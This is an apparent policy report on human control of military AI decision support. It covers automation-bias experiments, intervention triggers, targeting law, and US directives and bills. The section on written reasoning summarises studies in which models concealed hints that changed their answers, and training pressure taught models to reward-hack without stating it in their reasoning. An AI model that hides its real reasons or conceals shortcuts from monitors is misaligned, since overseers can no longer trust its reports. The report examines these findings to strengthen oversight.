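- **Level 2:** why, such as "a patrol reported a roadblock on the southern road".
- **Level 3:** what it expects to happen and how sure it is, such as "arrival 40 minutes later, with a small chance of flooding at the ford".

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested the levels of transparency in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and the software recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. The first plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information such as the commander's intent. Participants made better use of the advice as the display added levels, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

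Another Army experiment found that showing people more information does not always help. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright, Chen and colleagues had people guide a convoy with the help of a route planner that was right 66 per cent of the time. Those who saw the planner's reasons rejected more bad suggestions than those who saw none. A third group, which saw the reasons and further detail, including how old the reports were, did worse than the group that saw only the reasons and accepted more bad suggestions.

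This result should worry anyone designing a display that shows the age of every source, as the launcher's does. The extra detail probably caused the result because it was ambiguous, and participants could not easily tell whether a report several hours old still mattered. An age is more useful beside a limit, as in "6 min old, limit 10 min". This is a reasonable guess from one experiment, and a headquarters should test its own screens before relying on it.

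The wider evidence is moderately favourable. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 experiments and found promising effects on people's situation awareness and performance, generally without extra workload. But in most of these studies, the researchers had built the advisers to display reasons that truly described what the software had considered.

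A fluent written explanation can persuade people even when the answer is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI help in judging reviews and answering law-school logic questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and people and the AI together did no better than when people saw only the recommendation and the AI's confidence in it.

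In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) similarly found that a language model's explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources, and also when its explanation contradicted itself. If a model writes more consistently without becoming more accurate, users could therefore lose a useful warning.

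Explanations can reduce over-reliance on an AI when they make its answers quick to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, explanations that made a wrong route easy to spot reduced over-reliance. People had little reason to check an explanation when doing so took about as much effort as solving the maze.

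The ship report is much more like a hard maze than a film review. Three well-written paragraphs on why a cargo looked nuclear would probably have made the staff more confident. They could have read the relevant line of the manifest in a minute if it had been shown in the original on the same screen.

### Does written reasoning reflect what the model did?

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supplier may offer this text as a record of how the system reached its judgement. The text can be useful, but it may not accurately record that process. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum, while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of adding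 the ones and carrying.

Unmentioned influences are a more serious problem for a military user. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models disclose such influences. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had presumably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In a headquarters, the hint could be a line in the model's instructions saying that the commander expects an attack from the north. The model might then forecast an attack from the north and give good reasons about roads and fuel, without mentioning the commander's expectation.

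The problem looks smaller without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, tested models on pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered "yes" to both and argued plausibly each time. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The test is simple enough for any staff to copy. An analyst can ask whether the manifest points to nuclear cargo and then, in a fresh session, whether it points to ordinary industrial cargo.

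There is also good reason to think that written reasoning becomes more trustworthy as tasks get harder. A model can answer an easy question without writing anything, so what it writes may have no bearing on its answer. If a task is too long to finish without notes, the model has to rely partly on what it writes. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) supports this, finding that models had difficulty hiding their aims on tasks that required written steps. A chatbot may well need notes to reconcile a manifest with a dozen intercepts, but it does not need them to recognise a ship's name from a news story.

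Training can undo this advantage. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have seen an improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had already found a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they heavily penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat, it learned to cheat without stating its intention.

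A fielding authority should therefore ask the supplier whether training rewarded or penalised the reasoning text, and whether users see that text or a summary of it. Written reasoning helps readers find mistakes. If the chatbot wrote that a vacuum pump "is likely for enrichment", a reader could have challenged that step. But finding nothing suspicious in the text is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and nobody should record the text as the cause of the judgement.

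### A minimum record

When one headquarters passes a judgement to another, the receiving staff cannot look over the analyst's shoulder. They need a short record that travels with the claim. Five fields cover what would have mattered for the ship, and public accounts allow someone to fill them in only partly:

| Field | What the sender enters | The ship |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that could prove false, with its likelihood | "This ship is carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme." Likelihood not public |
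| Sources | Each source, its date and the exact passage | Intelligence related to the manifest; classified signals intelligence; open-source information. Dates and passages not public |
| Inference steps | How the claim follows from the sources, marking any step that no source states | From the combined sources to "nuclear components". No supporting passage public |
| Machine contribution | Which software, which version, and which steps it performed | A chatbot, name and version not public, combined the sources and identified the cargo. AI then put the finding into report format |
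| Human checks | Who compared what with what, when, and the result | Before release: none reported. Before boarding: officials examined the intelligence and rejected the claim |

A watch officer who received this record without the last entry would have seen that the claim depended on one step, which a chatbot had taken and nobody had checked. The obvious response would have been to phone the analyst and ask for the line in the manifest. In wartime a commander might still have sent the aircraft while someone made the call, but someone would have raised the question hours earlier.

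Software should fill in the sources and the machine contribution from its own logs, because people forget and chatbots invent references. Only the person who made a human check should record it, and the entry must state what was compared. An entry such as "Compared cargo description with manifest, line 14" commits the analyst to a specific check that another person can repeat, while "Reviewed by analyst" could mean only a spelling check. The form must also accept "none" and "unknown", or staff under pressure will write something more reassuring.

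An AI agent chooses what to query, as Richard and colleagues point out, so a list of the sources behind its final answer is not enough. An agent could search four databases, find no nuclear components in any of them, and cite only a fifth that did show them. The short record should therefore link to the full log and list the searches that found nothing.

Anyone who summarises or reformats a judgement should carry the record forward and add a line to it. Each claim also needs a permanent number, so that one judgement does not appear to confirm itself. A fleet headquarters might receive the ship report directly and then again in a regional command's summary. In a standard format, the copies would look like two reports unless they shared a number. If reports of this kind are right 80 per cent of the time, and the claim was as likely as not beforehand, two independent reports would raise its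 probability to 94 per cent, but two copies of one report leave it at 80 per cent.

Secrecy can prevent the sender from showing the source passage. A partner nation often has no right to see an intercept, and sometimes no right to know that it exists. The sender can then enter a neutral description and the name of an officer who has compared the claim with the original. This is weaker than showing the passage, but the receiving commander at least knows that someone made the comparison and whom to ask.

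The other objection is that the records take too much time. At three minutes each, 200 records a day would take ten hours of staff work. Routine labels from the launcher system do not need a full record, because a log and a test record already cover them. The full record is for judgements that leave the headquarters or could lead to the use of force, and those should be far fewer. To check the quality of the records, someone outside the originating team can pick ten each month, try to trace every claim to its source passage, and note how long this takes and how often the passage does not support the claim.

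## Deciding when a human must assess the judgement

At 40 alerts an hour, staff cannot examine every judgement with equal care, and they should not have to choose under pressure which ones to skip. An intervention trigger is a condition, set in advance, under which a person must assess the judgement on its merits before anyone acts on it.

Unconditional triggers apply whatever confidence the software reports, because they depend on the proposed action. Confidence triggers depend on how likely the judgement is to be right and whether staff can trust the confidence figure.

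| Trigger | Kind | Example | Can software detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal evaluation | Unconditional | Someone proposes an attack | Yes, from the proposed action |
| Protected site | Unconditional | A clinic within the blast radius | Only if the records are right |
| Nuclear use | Unconditional | Any step towards a launch | Yes |
| Irreversible or escalatory act | Unconditional | Boarding another state's ship | Only if staff have listed such acts |
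| Low confidence | Confidence | A figure below the limit for this decision | Yes |
| Unfamiliar input | Confidence | A new kind of netting | Partly |
| Old or conflicting data | Confidence | A patrol contradicts the drone | Yes, within connected systems |
| Use outside the envelope | Confidence | Snow, or video from too far away | Partly |
| Changed orders | Confidence | The commander now wants a bridge intact | Yes, if each order has a version number |

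### The law of targeting

The main treaty rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which also contains the duty to review new weapons.

| Provision | What it requires | What a person has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | In case of doubt, a person "shall be considered to be a civilian" | Whether doubt remains |
| Article 52(3) | In case of doubt about military use of a normally civilian object, such as a school, "it shall be presumed not to be so used" | What the building is used for now |
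| Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Attackers must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military and has no special protection | What else staff can check in time |
| Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | They must take "all feasible precautions" in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or minimise civilian harm | Whether another weapon or hour would do less harm |
| Article 57(2)(a)(iii) | They must not attack if expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" | Whether the advantage justifies the harm |
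| Article 57(2)(b) | An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that it would break these rules | Who watches for new information |

These duties fall on people. Article 57(2)(a) addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the 2015 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual likewise applied distinction and proportionality to persons, not weapons. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts duties of precaution and proportionality. It long disputed the presumption of civilian status, until the Pentagon revised the manual in July 2023 to instruct commanders to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective.

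The treaty sets no percentage for "doubt", and a classifier's confidence score cannot provide one. Suppose software reports "armed man, 94%" in a district where shepherds carry rifles. The label may well be right, but it does not show whether the man is a fighter. Classifier scores are even less useful for judging proportionality. Software can estimate that a strike would kill three civilians, but the value of destroying one launcher depends on what the commander is trying to achieve that day.

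An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a scenario in which a partner nation's software recommends a strike with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise it, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article proposes five questions for the legal officer, starting with whether the target is lawful on the evidence that staff hold "independent of the AI". Answering that question requires evidence other than the software's confidence score.

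The protocol does not mention software and does not require anyone to check every machine-generated label. A planner may use a classifier as part of the verification if that is reasonable. The duties in Article 57 apply only to attacks, so they do not cover a supply forecast or a launcher alert that sends out a second drone. They do apply once someone proposes to fire in response to that alert.

For protected sites, the usual trigger for human assessment is proximity to an entry on a no-strike list. This fails if the list is wrong, and the school in Minab was reportedly listed in the database as a military facility. A second trigger should therefore require human assessment of any fixed target whose present use nobody has recently confirmed. The software should be able to stop a strike by flagging a possible school, but its failure to flag one should never count as approval.

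### Nuclear use and other acts that staff cannot undo

The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office calls on militaries to name the decisions that must stay under human control "regardless of the merits" of AI. The bill it describes would prohibit three uses of AI, including launching or detonating nuclear weapons.

The case for an unconditional trigger is especially clear for nuclear warning systems, because nobody can test them against a series of real attacks. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles and rated the warning highly reliable. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a war with so few missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed them. He correctly reported a false alarm, using information that the system had not used in its rating.

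In Lima in November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account of the meeting. This understanding does not require a person to assess the machine-generated warning or intelligence report on which a leader might base that decision, and it contains no means of verification.

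The understanding reported from Shenzhen in November 2026 is broader but less definite. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, adds that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details and that China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". An officer who approves a machine's recommendation without reading it is arguably "involved", so even taken literally, the agreement would not require a human to assess the output of decision-support systems.

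Other acts need an unconditional trigger because a mistake could start a chain of events that the commander cannot stop. The planned boarding of the Chinese ship is an example, since it could have led to an exchange of fire that an apology would not have undone. Staff can ask whether they could reverse an act within hours and whether another government might respond to it with force. They also need to look at acts in combination. Moving one air-defence battery away from a city is easy to reverse, but if software recommends three such moves in separate messages and staff approve each one, the city may have no cover when an attack comes.

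### Directive 3000.09 and its 2026 revision

The 25 January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

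According to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that "human judgment" means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which does not have to include manual control of each shot. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version of the directive, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

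The directive places almost no requirements on decision support. An operator who clicks the first entry in a machine-ranked list has selected a target, and any weapon that then engages only that target can still count as semi-autonomous. The definition does not depend on how long the operator looked or what the operator knew.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon system is functional, so it should cover command software that selects and engages targets as well as drones and missiles. It proposes defining such a system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Under that wording, Maven would stay outside the definition as long as a person approved each strike. The paper also proposes covering any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include a program that only ranks targets. The revision would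 need to choose between these two scopes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions.

President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. No revised text appears to have been published as of early December, so the 2023 wording is still the latest available to the public. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the rules may stay secret.

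Another requirement in NSPM-11 does cover decision support, because it applies to all AI that national security agencies adopt. That AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. But NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". An agency could meet that definition by finding and correcting errors after staff had acted on them.

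### What Congress has enacted and proposed

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees when it waives Directive 3000.09. Each report must describe the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, according to the summary of section 1061 in AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. LawAI counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, including one for a standard framework to assess the models that the Pentagon uses. Neither provision requires anyone to assess a particular judgement. The previous year's act made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but it did not extend that principle to conventional targeting.

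The bill for fiscal year 2027 could go further. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate committee's draft would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". People would have to be able to supervise the systems, intervene and take manual control, and the systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's version is less detailed and instructs the Pentagon to update its own policy.

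The negotiated text that the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December was still a bill, and anyone relying on the summer drafts should first check which provisions are in the final act. As Liang describes it, even the Senate draft required supervision and records but did not specify that a person must assess each recommended target.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that "human judgment" has no definition and that the Pentagon can rewrite its directive without a vote. A statute would solve only the second problem. Several senators introduced bills, some of which repeat the directive's definition. Senator Gillibrand's bill (U.S. Congress), for instance, uses the same "select and engage" test, which by itself leaves out software that only makes recommendations. *Civilian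 Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) likewise finds that important gaps remain in the protection of civilians.

### Triggers that depend on confidence

These texts contain little about decision support, so a command has to write most of its own triggers for human assessment. The simplest is a confidence limit, but each decision needs its own limit, because a confidence level high enough for a drone flight may be too low for a strike.

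The other confidence triggers are for cases where the figure may be wrong. If the image is unfamiliar, the data are old, the sources conflict or the system is outside its envelope, the test record no longer supports a figure such as "95%". The trigger should then send the judgement to a person with the reason attached, such as "video 14 min old, limit 10 min". Staff should not guess a lower figure and compare that with the limit.

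The effect of changed orders on a judgement is easy to overlook because the judgement was right when the software made it. Suppose a planning tool ranks destroying a bridge first at 09:00, and at 09:20 the commander decides to cross that bridge, but the recommendation is still on the screen. If the software records which version of the orders each recommendation was based on, it can withdraw the recommendations that no longer apply and alert anyone who has already acted on them.

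The Cove adds triggers for coalition use. A second authority would review any recommended strike that exceeds a set level of expected civilian harm or comes from a partner's system. A flag for unknown training data or a recently updated model would not stop a strike, but would change what staff must document. This may be too weak for a recent update, which puts nearly all the old test results in doubt. Until testers have new results, an update flag should require a human to assess the recommendation before anyone acts on it.

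Too many triggers can send reviewers more judgements than they can assess. If five triggers each fire independently on a tenth of judgements, about 41 per cent of judgements will need human assessment. At 40 judgements an hour, that is about 16 an hour, but one reviewer who takes four minutes over each can assess only 15. Before adopting a set of triggers, staff should run them on a week of recorded judgements and count how often they fire.

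Each trigger also needs a default for when nobody answers. For a proposed strike, the default should be not to fire. For a warning of an incoming missile, waiting can be more dangerous than acting, so the commander has to decide beforehand what the crew or the system may do.

### A rule for reviews that the law does not require

Many judgements raise no legal or strategic question, and a command can decide whether to review them by weighing the burden of a review against the losses it would prevent. Suppose software predicts whether a farm track will carry the brigade's fuel lorries. Let p be the probability that the prediction is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong one, c the burden of a review, and d the share of errors a review catches.

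Without a review, the expected cost is (1 − p) × L. With one, the brigade pays for the review and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses:

c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L

The review is worthwhile if the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

**(1 − p) × d × L > c**

If the lorries get stuck, ten people lose 50 minutes each, so L is 500 person-minutes. An engineer can check a prediction against soil maps in four minutes and catches 60 per cent of errors, so c is 4 and d is 0.6.

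| Chance of being right (p) | Cost of an error (L) | Expected saving from review | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 500 | 0.03 × 0.6 × 500 = 9 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 500 | 0.01 × 0.6 × 500 = 3 | No |
| 0.99 | 50,000 | 0.01 × 0.6 × 50,000 = 300 | Yes |

The brigade can skip the review if the error rate is no higher than c ÷ (d × L), which is about 1.3 per cent for the fuel lorries. By the 3/n rule, 225 independent trials without an error would support a rate within that limit.

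Suppose the same track has to carry a column of 250 people, who would each lose 200 minutes. L is then 50,000, and the tolerable error rate falls to about 0.00013, or 1 in 7,500. Showing that the rate is this low would take about 22,500 trials without an error. At the pace of the launcher team, which staged 60 encounters in four months, those trials would take 125 years. The brigade should therefore review every such prediction, even if the screen shows "99.99%".

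The rule assumes that p is calibrated for cases like this one. If the estimate of p comes from few trials, staff should use a pessimistic value. The upper bound after 100 error-free trials, 3 per cent, is high enough to require a review, but the bound after 300 is not.

The rule also assumes that reviewers never reject a correct judgement. If they wrongly reject 2 per cent of correct predictions, and each rejection causes a detour that adds 100 minutes, the confidence needed to skip the review falls from 98.7 to about 98 per cent. The rule leaves out the effect of delay unless staff add it to c. For example, a launcher that stays in one place for 30 minutes on average has about a 12 per cent chance of leaving during a four-minute review.

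When reviewers are busy, c is more than the time a review takes, because each added review displaces another. If the least valuable review on an engineer's list would save nine minutes, replacing it loses that saving, so c is nine minutes rather than the four spent on the review. The engineer should then skip fuel-lorry predictions that have at least a 97 per cent chance of being right.

Errors must also be separate events whose harms add up. If one wrong soil map affects 30 predictions, the harm is 30 times as great, and reviewing the map once would be better than reviewing each of the 30 predictions.

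The value of d is often the least certain. A headquarters might assume 0.6 when its reviewers catch only one error in ten. With d at 0.1, the expected saving at p = 0.97 is only 1.5 minutes, too little to justify a review under the rule. Skipping the review is sensible for a minor supply decision, but where errors are serious, a low d is a reason to improve the review rather than skip it.

### Why the rule cannot override legal duties

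To apply the rule to a strike, staff would have to assign a value to civilian lives. The case for checking would also weaken as the pace increased, because c grows when reviewers are busy. A headquarters could then justify leaving targets unverified by attacking more of them. The protocol applies to each attack separately, so a good average over a thousand strikes does not justify an unverified strike.

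Legal evaluations also have no p in the required sense. Testers can find out whether a vehicle was a launcher, but they cannot establish by surveying the ground afterwards what harm would have been "excessive" on the information available at the time.

The law allows for practical limits, because it requires only "feasible" precautions. Feasibility depends on time and danger, so a commander under fire can check less than one who is planning tomorrow's strikes. But the law does not permit people to skip verification they have time for just because software outputs a figure of 99 per cent.

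A harder objection is that software may one day verify targets better than people do, and people could then die because human reviewers overruled correct warnings. That would be a good reason to require the software's check as well as the person's, and a second officer before anyone overrides a warning that civilians are present. The review rule can add checks to the legal minimum, but it cannot remove any.

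### When should people exercise control?

People who agree that humans must control the use of force still disagree about when. Two cases help test their positions. In the first, jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator 15 minutes before the drone reaches the launcher it was sent to attack. In the second, a ship's crew first detects 20 incoming missiles at 24 kilometres. The missiles are travelling at 300 metres a second, which leaves 80 seconds before impact.

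One position is that a person should approve each strike. According to Gizmodo, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would give a human commander the final say on any course of action by an autonomous weapon. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) quotes a press release in which Representative Don Beyer, who backs a separate bipartisan bill, said that no machine should have the power to decide on its own to kill a person. Requiring approval lets an investigator establish who approved a strike, and it gives the approver a last chance to notice a school in the target area.

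If a drone has no link when it arrives, nobody can approve its attack at that point. It can still attack the launcher that a person selected before take-off, but must otherwise turn back. The original version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) took this approach, barring semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets after losing contact. Approving each engagement separately fails against the 20 missiles because it leaves only four seconds for each.

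ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive this minimum, and defensive systems that have to react at once would be exempt. The main advantage of setting the minimum in law is that the Pentagon could not quietly abolish it. The exemption is necessary for the missiles, since a missile at this speed covers its last 1,500 metres in five seconds. The drone would need a waiver before it took off, so the person's real decision would come at the planning stage.

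A five-second window is long enough to stop an obvious mistake, but not to examine evidence. Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation from Lavender, a system used to identify people as targets in Gaza, and critics consider even that far too short. The Israeli military disputes the reports. ARI presents the window as a way to keep approval from becoming automatic, and complying with it would not prove that a human had assessed the judgement. The window would also not cover the hours of machine-assisted planning that come before a strike.

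Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that final approval comes far too late, because by then software has positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that narrow the human's choices. Approving every intermediate step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They want developers to build the commander's intent into the software beforehand, so that human choices limit every automated choice.

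Setting limits in advance works for the drone if they are concrete, such as one type of launcher, one valley and an expiry time of 15:00. The drone still cannot respond to a ceasefire at 14:50 or a family that has just stopped beside the launcher. Setting limits works well for missile defence because the crew can define the threat by speed, height and direction, but the limits can still be wrong. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The British inquiry found that the system's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad.

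"Commander's intent" is much harder to turn into limits than "objects faster than 250 metres a second". Testers can confirm that software never fires outside a valley, but they have no comparable test for whether it has correctly interpreted the commander's aim there. Annett and Giordano are right that control has to begin before the final click, but they do not show that early control can replace a later human review of facts that nobody knew when the commander set the limits.

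Some advocate letting software make more decisions itself when operations move quickly. CSIS argues that people cannot process the data or keep up with the pace of large-scale drone warfare, where three to six people may now be needed to strike one target with one drone. It adds that most unmanned systems become useless when they lose their link, and that Russia is already learning from fully autonomous drones in combat. It warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", but also wants failures to be evaluated systematically as autonomy expands.

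Both hard cases favour delegation, since it lets the drone continue its mission and the ship defend itself in time. But ARI observes that errors are most dangerous in the same conditions that make autonomy valuable, because nobody can recall a weapon that is out of contact. The long experience with missile defence supports delegation less than it seems to, because Aegis and Patriot, the established US systems, run on fixed rules that engineers can trace and mostly track fast objects in open sky. A learned classifier looking for lorries among farm buildings has a much harder task and fails less predictably.

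Most headquarters work resembles neither case. A staff choosing tomorrow's targets can still reach its commander and is not facing a missile that will arrive in 80 seconds, so it has time to spend ten minutes on a building. The Iran campaign averaged about 340 targets a day. Ten minutes of human assessment for each would have taken 57 hours of work a day, or about seven people on eight-hour shifts. Assessing the first day's 1,000 targets that same day would have taken 21 people. That is a small addition for a force whose targeting cell had more than 2,000 staff in 2003.

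A command will not always have ten minutes for a time-sensitive target, so it needs different rules for different situations. The Cove proposes a matrix of five targeting phases, three tempos and three roles for AI, and leaves Australian Defence to fill in the 45 cells. For a planned strike on a fixed site, the entry should require a person to assess the target and approve the attack. For missile defence, the entry could allow the system to fire within narrow limits, with a crew able to stop it. For a drone that may lose its link, the entry should require a person to choose the target before launch and set the time after which the drone must turn back.

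## Making sure the human assessment is a real check

An officer ordered to assess every planned strike can comply by glancing at the label and clicking "approve". That approval looks the same in the record as one that took half an hour. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what it fails to report, makes such a glance more likely. The same staff can also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

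### What a reviewer needs

| Need | Example from the launcher system | Signs that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information independent of the software | A foot patrol's report | The reviewer's written reasons only repeat the screen |
| Competence | Knowing what a fuel lorry looks like under netting | The reviewer misses errors even with plenty of time |
| Time | Enough minutes to watch the video | Reviews get shorter as the queue grows, and source files stay unopened |
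| Authority to refuse | A refusal stops the action until someone answers it | Nobody refuses a target that a senior officer wants |

A reviewer who checks a target against the same record used to select it will confirm any mistake in that record. This may be why several reviews of the site in Minab changed nothing.

Extra competence cannot fully make up for a lack of time. Richard and colleagues cite studies of people supervising vehicles and robots remotely, in which the time available to intervene often mattered more than experience. They also cite research in which more automation improved routine performance but left people worse at recovering when the automation failed.

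Small procedural details can weaken an officer's authority. For example, a tired officer has a reason to approve a machine's judgement if approving takes one click but refusing requires a written page.

### Experiments on following wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then saw advice that was randomly right or wrong, which the survey attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. After seeing it, they could change their answer.

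Among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 20 per cent were likely to switch after AI advice. The figure rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the range and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the top of the range contains few people, because only 25 participants fully answered both questions on AI knowledge. Switching was not necessarily an error either, because the advice was often right.

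Future officers did better on the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the survey group 18.2 per cent. The cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was human made little difference.

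Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that West Point's training may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, and they were volunteers earning a small course bonus. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, so the analysis does not support the idea that knowing about AI is enough to prevent this.

The finding that both groups rejected good advice in about 45 per cent of rounds is probably misleading. The 702 members of the public had five easy rounds each and received AI advice in 45 per cent of rounds, which makes about 1,580 easy rounds with advice. The published percentage is based on nearly the same number, 1,592, so it seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice. Someone who was right from the start and kept their answer would then count as rejecting the AI.

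The nine-country survey gives better evidence of distrust. People switched most often for a well-tested human analyst and less often for an equally well-tested AI. Those with the lowest general trust in AI also paid little attention to how well tested it was, so a test report may do little to persuade a sceptical reviewer.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people advice they could not check. Participants saw eight pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian, for two-thirds of a second each. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

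| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot had warned participants that it could be wrong. In the laboratory, those who deferred to it had been less confident in their first answer (49 per cent on average) than those who kept theirs (66 per cent). A headquarters will usually ask for review of its doubtful cases, and reviewers are likely to be unsure about these too.

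*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to headquarters conditions. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a command-and-control simulation with either a robot or a human adviser that helped with tasks such as validating targets. They then had to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets (48 per cent) changed their judgement, with almost no difference between robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The results show that the first recommendation on the screen could influence a commander's view of proportionality, a judgement the law leaves to people. They do not show that the advice made anyone's judgement worse, because the dilemma had no correct answer.

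| Experiment | Like a headquarters | Unlike a headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Nine countries | Little time, partly hidden aircraft | Untrained public, no consequences |
| West Point | Future officers | An unfamiliar task, done alone in about 12 minutes |
| Random robot advice | Nobody learned which earlier decisions were right | A memory test with no other source to consult |
| Three-month simulation | Military work with a familiar adviser | One written dilemma, with no facts to verify |

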